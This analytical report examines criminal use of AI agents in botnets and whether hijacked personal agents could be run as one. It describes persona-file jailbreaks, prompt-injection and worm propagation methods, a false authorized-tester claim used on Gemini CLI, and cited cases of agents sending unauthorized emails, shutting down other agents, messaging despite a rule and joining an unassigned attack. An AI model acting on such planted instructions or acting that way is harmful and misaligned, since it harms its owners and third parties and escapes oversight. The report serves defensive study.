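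5. The malware installs Hermes Agent, an open-source agent that the AI company Nous Research released earlier in 2026, and replaces its persona file.

The operators used a 39-line persona file and did not alter the agent's code. The file names the agent GH0ST and casts it as a senior hacker without ethical limits. It instructs the agent to keep its access to the machine and do whatever the operator asks over Telegram. It also ranks what to steal, with API keys for AI services above server logins, access tokens and databases. The operators could resell the API keys, as other thieves do, or use them to pay for the botnet's model.

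Hermes Agent sends each task with the persona to a language model, runs the commands the model returns, and reports the result in the same Telegram chat.

The Carbonato attackers replaced the persona of a copy of OpenClaw they had just installed, on a server whose owner may never have used an AI agent. Updating OpenClaw or choosing skills carefully would not have kept Carbonato out. An outsider might also replace the persona of an agent the owner already runs, to hijack it permanently.

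Breaking in through exposed Docker services was not new either. In 2025, Akamai found malware that attacked open Docker services, possibly to lay the groundwork for a botnet. ELLIO's *What Gets Deployed via Exposed Docker APIs* counts more than 1,000 addresses a day scanning for such services. Carbonato's operators were active before Hermes Agent existed, since their oldest packages date from 2024, and they added the agent in 2026.

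### What the agent adds to a remote shell

Hermes Agent saves the operators work but gives them no extra access, because by the time it is running they can already log in to the server and run any command. With an ordinary remote shell, a person has to find out what each server contains, write suitable commands, read the output and choose the next step. An operator with an agent can instead ask for all the model keys in one sentence from a phone. This helps most when the seized servers differ, because each may keep its keys in a different place.

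The most detailed record of the work agents save botnet operators comes from the second botnet. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, published by Trend Micro's research arm, analyzes 200 session logs, dated March 19 to April 21, 2026, from a Russian-speaking man who used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to control eight computers at a dental clinic and get into its database. He asked in Russian which machines were online, or what files were on the doctor's computer, and the agent sent the commands and reported back. Instead of an agent, the clinic's computers ran a short conventional script that checked his server for commands every five seconds.

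The title refers to the day he moved the botnet to a new server. He told the agent to study a migration guide it had helped write, and the new server was running six minutes later. But when he came back from a break an hour and a half later, no machines had connected to it. The agent eventually found that the old server was still taking some of the traffic and told him to shut it down. All the machines were back two hours and 40 minutes after he began, which is still fast for someone who did none of the debugging.

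TrendAI also writes that he did "just 11% of the work himself". The 11% is his share of the text in the logs, which is a poor measure of work because language models are wordy. The logs do support the broader claim that the agent wrote the code, ran the commands and found most of the faults.

A more lasting advantage was that a new session could rebuild the whole operation elsewhere from three text files, about five kilobytes in total. Taking down his server would have delayed him by a few hours at most. Another criminal could use the same files.

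An agent can also supply skill that its operator lacks. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) describes a French-speaking man who could not find his own output files. In nine days in November, he gave 1,801 instructions to a copy of Hermes Agent that no longer refused harmful requests. The agent attacked more than 50 targets and stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. The security firm SOCRadar reconstructed the case from his server. He typed about 200 instructions a day, so the agent made up for his lack of skill more than it saved him time.

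The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that the attackers who got into the ministry in June or July ran Hermes Agent in a mode that executes commands without approval. The agent explored the network, searched files and looked for ways to gain higher privileges. The attackers had separate malware, called Hades, for keeping their access.

Paganini (2026) reports in *Thailand’s Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* that Hunt.io, which found the operation, called it "largely driven by Hermes". That description can only apply to the work after the break-in, because Hunt.io could not tell how the attackers first got in. Hunt.io also found no sign that they had taken the files the agent catalogued.

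### What it costs in model access and reliability

Unlike an ordinary remote shell, an agent needs a language model for every decision. Carbonato's agents all send their requests through a model gateway that the operators control. If defenders shut down that gateway, every agent in the botnet would stop working at once, although the operators could still log in to the servers directly.

The cost of model use probably also limited a campaign that Unit 42 traced to a Chinese-speaking attacker. He ran Hermes Agent on his own server, gave it orders over Telegram and used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a session on May 7, the agent first tried to break into servers running Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It found 84, but only one ran a vulnerable version, and that server lacked a setting the attack needed. The agent then chose the automation program n8n as a new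 target by itself and found 25,209 exposed systems in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked roughly 40 and found three running old versions, but could not break into any of them.

Unit 42 nevertheless concludes that the campaign confirms a working autonomous attack capability, and that the agent did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes. The agent's search for new targets is impressive, but hundreds of hours seems high for checking 40 addresses, and the agent never completed a break-in. The attacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organizations and running commands on 11 servers with conventional scripts.

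Model companies can also cut off an attacker's access. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked some requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Gemini CLI helped its operator with most tasks after he falsely claimed to be an authorized tester. But it refused to write a program that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible, and he gave up on the idea.

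Carbonato's operators avoided this problem by using ordinary scripts for spreading. A script can search a network every five minutes with no charge per attempt and no risk of refusal. An agent is better suited to the less predictable work that follows a break-in.

AI agents used in attacks work fast, but they can fail, and they leave many traces. In one of the Gemini CLI sessions, the agent found a route toward a company's internal systems but lost track of the task because the conversation grew too long. The agent in Unit 42's case made a worse mistake. When its operator asked for a file server, it started one in his home directory, which put his API keys, target lists and logs on the internet. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's researchers found a similar weakness in an automated attack by Russian-speaking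 hackers.

These cases probably make criminal agents look clumsier than they are. ThreatDown, TrendAI, Unit 42, Hunt.io and SOCRadar all made these findings because an operator or an agent had left a server open. Operators who secured their servers would be missing from this record.

Carelessness was only one reason for the poor results. Over his whole campaign, the Gemini CLI operator cracked 29 administrator accounts on WordPress sites, broke into one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. TrendAI concluded that AI lets one person attempt more but does not guarantee success on a large scale.

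### When an agent is both tool and victim

In the two botnets and the other campaigns, the attackers used the agent as a tool. None of the accounts describes a personal agent among the victims.

Carbonato's attackers could easily end up using one AI agent to steal from another. Some of the rented servers that run OpenClaw may also have an open Docker control service. An intruder with administrator rights on such a server could read the owner's agent files, and Hermes Agent's persona would direct it to look for the model key first. According to Antipov, ThreatDown advises anyone with an infected server to replace the AI keys stored on it and watch for further use of the old ones. It does not recommend blocking Hermes Agent, which is a legitimate program.

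In February 2026, an attacker compromised a software package for the coding assistant Cline, and the altered package reportedly installed OpenClaw, a personal agent, on users' machines without their consent. If the package did nothing else, the attacker had not yet hijacked any agents. A new copy of OpenClaw has no model key or messaging account, and by default its gateway accepts connections only from the same machine. To build a botnet from these copies, the attacker would also have had to start the gateways, give them access to a model and set up a way to send them commands.

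The case does show another way to get agents onto many computers. The package installed OpenClaw itself, so the attacker did not have to find people who already had it, as someone using the false-name attack would. Security software might also miss the agent, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program that many developers install deliberately.

### Reports from October to December

The attacks reported in the autumn again used agents that belonged to the attackers. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, from November 4, describes one operator who directed 12 agents against organizations, including Taiwan's emergency services, in 11 countries. The hackers Google investigated had their own system, called exploit_agent.

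Later that month, the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation published the first results of a daily scan for 15 programs that use language models to find and attack vulnerable systems. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) counts about 4,200 exposed installations on November 23. One program, ARTEX, accounted for around 70% on most days. People had installed these tools to attack systems or to test them with permission, so the total is not a count of hijacked personal agents. Over two weeks, Shadowserver's decoys received traffic from only just over 80 addresses running such programs.

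None of these reports describes a botnet made from owners' hijacked agents. The closest is NadMesh, a botnet that seeks out exposed AI programs. According to QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis*, it collects the addresses of six kinds of program, including Ollama and n8n but not OpenClaw, and tries more than 20 ways to run code on them. After a break-in, it installs conventional malware and uses the machine to search for more victims. An operator could add OpenClaw to the targets without changing the rest of the design, but would then control the machine the agent runs on and might have no use for the agent itself.

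## Whether many agents could be seized and run as one

An outsider could probably seize between a few dozen and a few thousand personal agents through open control panels alone. There is no public record of anyone running such a group as one. A botnet operator has to recruit agents, get orders to them repeatedly, and earn more by keeping them than by robbing each one once. The evidence that someone could do this with personal agents is strongest for recruitment and weakest for profit.

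### How many exposed agents an outsider could use

The July scan found about 54,000 exposed OpenClaw panels, but few would be useful to a botnet operator. The operator needs a panel they can get into, a running agent behind it, a model key that still works, and an owner who doesn't notice.

A panel without a login almost certainly runs a version from before January 30, when OpenClaw made logins mandatory. The estimate therefore starts with the share of panels running older versions, then applies the share of those that had no login.

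| Step | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels that answered a scan in July | 54,000 | 54,000 | Measured by Censys |
| Real agents, still running | 80% | 100% | Assumed |
| Version older than the mandatory login | 5% | 40% | Low: assumed. High: upper limit from Censys's January count |
| No login, among those old versions | 4% | 15% | Measured in January, on weak samples |
| Working model key | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
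| Owner notices nothing for a month | 50% | 90% | Assumed |
| **Usable agents** | **about 20** | **about 2,600** | |

Censys saw 21,639 panels on January 31. If all of them were still online in July and no owner had ever updated, they would make up 40% of the July total. The 4% is the number of gateways reported to have no authentication, just over 900, divided by that January count, though the report may be unreliable. The 15% is O'Reilly's eight open panels divided by the total of those eight and the 47 that had a working login, leaving out the unclear cases. The high case therefore assumes that hardly anyone fixed anything after January, which is very unlikely.

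No published scan measures how many owners have updated, how many exposed agents hold a working key, or how soon owners notice an intruder. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring owners' settings, using OpenClaw configuration files that people had posted on GitHub by late April. Of the 82 readable files, 51 configured a gateway login, but only 2 of the 14 from active deployments did. The gateway can generate a token by itself, so the low count doesn't show that fewer agents require a login than assumed in the table. None of the 82 files turned on the sandbox, so an intruder who got in would probably find the shell unrestricted.

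The login accounts for most of the drop from 54,000. If an attacker found a flaw that let strangers past the login in current versions, the pool would depend on how many owners had not yet installed the fix. If 50% to 90% of owners had not, and the other assumptions stayed the same, the attacker could use about 5,000 to 40,000 agents. OpenClaw's login had several gaps in February, so another one is possible. But the maintainers fixed ClawJacked within a day, and the pool would shrink as owners updated.

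Attackers can also recruit agents without using open panels. The middle case for the false-name attack, for example, was about 2,500 agents from one skill. None of these methods can recruit more than the total number of personal agents, which is unknown. Zhang and colleagues cite 40,000 active OpenClaw instances from the project's usage data in April. Censys saw more than twice as many exposed panels that month, so the usage data must miss a large share of instances.

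### How one order could reach many agents

In February, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a web page could give an attacker ongoing control of an agent. According to MITRE, which dates the case to February 3, the page contained an instruction that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control the model. The model then silently called a tool that runs commands without restriction. The resulting script added instructions to the text the model reads in later sessions, and from then on the attacker could send new commands from a remote server, even if the owner closed the page. The demonstration establishes the mechanism, but not how many agents would keep following the server's commands, or for how long.

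Thousands of owners had already set up something similar on purpose. When an agent joined Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, the site's instructions added a recurring task to the agent's timer. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this task told the agent to fetch a file from the site at intervals of four hours or more and follow the instructions in it. Moltbook's owner, or anyone who broke into the site, could therefore have given orders to every agent that had signed up.

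Agents also read strangers' posts. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* calls the feed an "unauthenticated control plane", meaning anyone could use it to steer the agents without logging in to them.

Zenity, another security firm, tried this on real agents. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that its researchers got more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries to respond in less than a week, using only Moltbook's normal features. They asked the agents only for a harmless signal. This is the closest public case to one person directing many other people's agents.

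This is still short of a botnet. Even if each of the 1,000 endpoints was a different owner's agent, that would be about 6% of the 17,000 owners in Moltbook's database in January. An agent that will visit a web address may still refuse to install malware or forward its owner's mail.

A shared document can serve the same purpose as a feed. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, an outsider persuaded an agent to write a "constitution" with them and link to it from its memory file. *Caging the Agents* (2026) explains that the document was on a GitHub page that outsiders could edit. The outsider later added "holidays" that called for harmful behavior. Shapira and colleagues report that the agent then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from the Discord server and sent unauthorized emails. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked.

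The possible channels differ in who can close them. The times below are rough judgments, based on past cases where there are any.

| Channel | What the operator needs | Who could close it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open control panels | A separate connection to each panel | Each owner, or the hosting company | Weeks or months for owners, days for a host |
| Update to an installed skill | The skill's publishing account | ClawHub | Hours to days after a report |
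| Stolen messaging tokens | A token for each agent | The owner or the messaging company | Minutes per token, once someone notices |
| OpenClaw's own updates | The maintainers' publishing access | The maintainers and the package registry | Probably hours |
| Pages that agents poll | A page or post that many agents read | The site's owner or its host | Hours on a cooperative site, longer on the attacker's own server |

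Open panels can't all be shut off from one place, but three hosting companies hosted nearly three quarters of the addresses in Hunt.io's sample. Those companies could put many of the panels out of attackers' reach by blocking the gateway's port or warning their customers.

ClawHub can delete a malicious skill quickly once it knows about it, but noticing one takes longer. JFrog described a malicious skill in March that people could still download in mid-May. An update to a skill reaches an agent only when somebody installs it, so an attacker would do better with a skill that fetches its instructions from an outside page each time.

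Stolen messaging tokens are a poor way to control many agents at once, because most do not let an attacker command the agent, and the attacker would need a different token for each agent.

A corrupted OpenClaw release would reach the most agents. The February attack on the coding assistant Cline shows that this is realistic, since Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it reached thousands of systems. The attack began with a prompt injection in the title of a bug report. Cline used an AI system to sort these reports, which any GitHub user could open, and nobody checked the titles for hostile instructions. Cline's users received empty copies of OpenClaw, whereas a corrupted release would go to agents that already had their owners' keys and accounts. The maintainers could withdraw the release, but this would not clean the machines that had installed it.

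The channels that reach many agents at once therefore depend on a company or project that can close them. A sensible attacker would use such a channel only for the first command, which would install ordinary malware that can fall back on several servers of its own.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An operator could also let the agents recruit others. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and written instructions can spread the same way if each agent that accepts them also passes them on.

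Zhang and colleagues built such a worm for OpenClaw and tested it on a private network. An infected agent in a shared chat persuades another agent to add text to its operating rules. The text contains a task to run at the start of every session and an instruction to pass the text on to others in the agent's chats. The researchers ran 2,250 trials across three routes (a web page, a ClawHub skill and a direct message), three tasks and five models. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the text, ran the task after a restart and then passed the text on.

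Overall, 63% of the trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for the model Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Attacks through skills succeeded most often, at 82%. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, with up to eight exchanges in each. On Kimi-K2.5, only 22% of first attempts succeeded, but later attempts raised the rate to 40%.

The worm could also spread beyond one agent. Zhang and colleagues ran 90 chains of up to five agents. Infections through a skill went 4.8 steps on average, and those through a web page went 4.1. Those through direct messages went only 3.0, because each model reworded the instructions and gradually weakened them. In a separate test, no agent removed the worm's text by itself over five restarts. One of the tasks told the agent to fetch further orders from a web address, so a worm of this kind could include its own command channel.

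The paper then projects these results onto 40,000 agents. If each agent meets five others per cycle and owners clean 5% of the infected agents in that time, the share infected by the worm levels off at 95% to 97%. If owners clean half of the infected agents each cycle, the share still levels off at 37% to 58%.

The figure of five contacts is an assumption, and it is probably far too high for personal agents. Most talk mainly to their owners, and by default OpenClaw ignores strangers until the owner approves them. In the model, any agent can also meet any other. If only a tenth of real agents share a chat with other people's agents, a worm that travels through chats cannot reach the other nine tenths, however persuasive its messages are. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly, because live chats are busier and people may step in.

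Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a busier internal platform, where more than 100 agents had weeks of shared history. The researchers sent one agent a message disguised as a relay game. It asked for the agent's user's private wallet data and told the agent to forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, then kept circulating for more than 12 minutes until the agents reached their action limits. It used over 100 model calls at the victims' expense. Six agents are too few to estimate how far such a message would spread. Elsewhere on the platform, a small fraction of agents had adopted security habits that limited the spread of attacks.

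Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) give more reason for doubt in *Mind Viruses*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite self-spreading texts and kept the versions that spread best. They tested these on a chain of agents modeled on OpenClaw. Each agent talked to the next, then lost the conversation and kept only its files. Some harmful texts did spread, including one that made agents delete files and one that made them run an unknown installer. An agent with such a text in its persona file infected the next one about 55% of the time.

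But the results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the text was already in its persona file, and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model is not always safer. A text meant to steal secrets never spread among agents using Haiku. On a local copy of Moltbook, where agents read posts instead of private messages, the texts stopped working, except for a hybrid version that used an ordinary script to overwrite the persona file and had moderate success.

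Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the harmful texts almost completely. They evolved more than 150 new texts against it, and none got past the first agent. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the most specific warning only reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%. The two teams used different models and attacks, but the wording probably matters too. The successful warning told agents to distrust any request to pass something on, and a worm needs that request to spread. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped Zhang and colleagues' worm in every trial, but a list of permitted shell commands stopped only the worm's task, and the agents went on infecting others.

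Evidence from the real Moltbook supports the doubters. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to March 18 and found about 2,000 designed to spread themselves, from around 400 authors. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the activity. A few other agents copied the post, but no one copied it from them, and the posts ended soon after the seven accounts stopped. An attacker also has little need for a worm on a site where every agent can see every post, because flooding the site is easier.

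Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, suggest why a bad instruction might spread easily once it has started. Their agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When the researchers gave them another agent's half-finished harmful work and told them to continue, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. However, the researchers inserted this work directly into the agent's history, which a stranger in a chat cannot normally do, and they did not observe harmful behavior spreading from one agent to the next in a chain.

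### What would make a hijacked population worth keeping

Most of a botnet's usual uses, including the ransomware attacks that Spira and colleagues mention, require computers, not agents. A cheap rented server is also poorly suited to mining cryptocurrency.

Attackers do have reasons to keep control of the agents themselves. The agents run the same few programs and install skills from the same marketplace, so one method can work on thousands of them. Differences between programs only partly prevent this. Hermes Agent's built-in scanner blocked Zhang and colleagues' original attacks every time, but rewritten versions succeeded in 57% of 60 trials.

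An operator can also give orders in plain language, so the same sentence could suit a Mac in Vienna and a server in Singapore.

The accounts are probably the most valuable part to an attacker. Through them, a hijacked agent can write to the victim's colleagues from the victim's own address and read last month's messages to learn how the victim writes, which an ordinary bot on a hacked router cannot do. Fraud of this kind takes time and careful reading, and an agent can do that work for the attacker. An attacker could also use many agents to manipulate opinion. In another Microsoft test, the attacker got one agent to post a false accusation and nudged a few others to support it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence, without the attacker having to post.

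None of these experiments measured income, and criminals have so far mostly chosen quick theft, as in ClawHavoc. This makes sense because every extra day on the machine gives the owner another chance to notice a strange bill or message.

### What would break it up

When many agents run the same program, a single patch can block the attacker's way in and protect most agents that have not yet been hijacked. It does less for agents that an outsider already controls, because the update does not remove instructions the outsider has planted.

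The model companies have more power over a large group of agents than anyone has over an ordinary botnet. Every plain-language order has to pass through a model, and a handful of companies run the models behind most agents. A company that saw the same odd instruction arrive from thousands of customers within an hour could block the text or suspend those customers' keys. OpenAI has disabled an account it linked to the attacker in Unit 42's case. Suspending victims' keys would be a harder decision, because it would also stop their agents' legitimate work.

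An operator who sent one order to a thousand hijacked agents would routinely find that some obeyed, some refused and some misunderstood. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, Kimi-K2.5 saved the planted text 65% of the time but ran the task only 48% of the time, often because it recognized the command as dangerous. Some agents passed the worm on without ever running the task. Some might also tell their owners. In the *Mind Viruses* tests, agents that had received the warning often persuaded infected agents to clean their own files.

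An operator could avoid most of these problems by installing ordinary malware, which does not refuse orders or send them through a model company. But that would remove most of the reason to target agents. The operator would have a conventional botnet on machines that happen to run agents, perhaps keeping the agents for occasional jobs such as searching a mailbox. A large hijacked population seems most likely to take this form.

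### Agents that run their own models

Two of the best defenses are unavailable against an agent whose model runs on the owner's hardware. No company can revoke a key to cut off the agent's access to the model, and no company sees the agent's instructions. An intruder who controls the machine could also replace the model with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Hardware limits how many seized agents could be run as one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whose names indicate sizes of 27 billion to 122 billion parameters. One of the test machines had an H100, a data center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Very few personal agents run on comparable hardware, and a cheap rented server can run only a small model, which would be slower and less reliable at long tasks.

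An operator who lost access to the owners' keys would not need to run a model on the hijacked machines. The operator could point the agents at Ollama servers that other people had left open, or at a model gateway like the one Carbonato's operators ran. This would weaken the model companies' control, but the open servers could become unavailable at any time, and a hosting company could shut down the gateway.

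### An AI system as the operator

Some writers argue that the operator might be an AI system acting on its own. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes this from a worm that a person launches. In its tests, models broke into a machine, stole its login credentials and started a copy of the agent there. In the comments on *personality self replicators*, a LessWrong post about OpenClaw-style agents that copy themselves, one reader expects such agents to deploy improved copies until one "family" fills every available niche. Another thinks an early outbreak would be useful as a warning. The closest real event involved OpenAI's test agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), citing the research group METR, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined an attack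 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No attacker directed them. In the paper's replication, 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents worked on an isolated network, and one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for some of them to start coordinating. In one version, 39 of 50 agents that lacked a key they needed posted there despite a rule against messaging other workers. This is good evidence that agents can organize themselves without an attacker, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident were all one company's test agents. Taking over thousands of strangers' agents would also require a way into each one, and an AI operator would face the same logins, refusals and takedowns as a human one.
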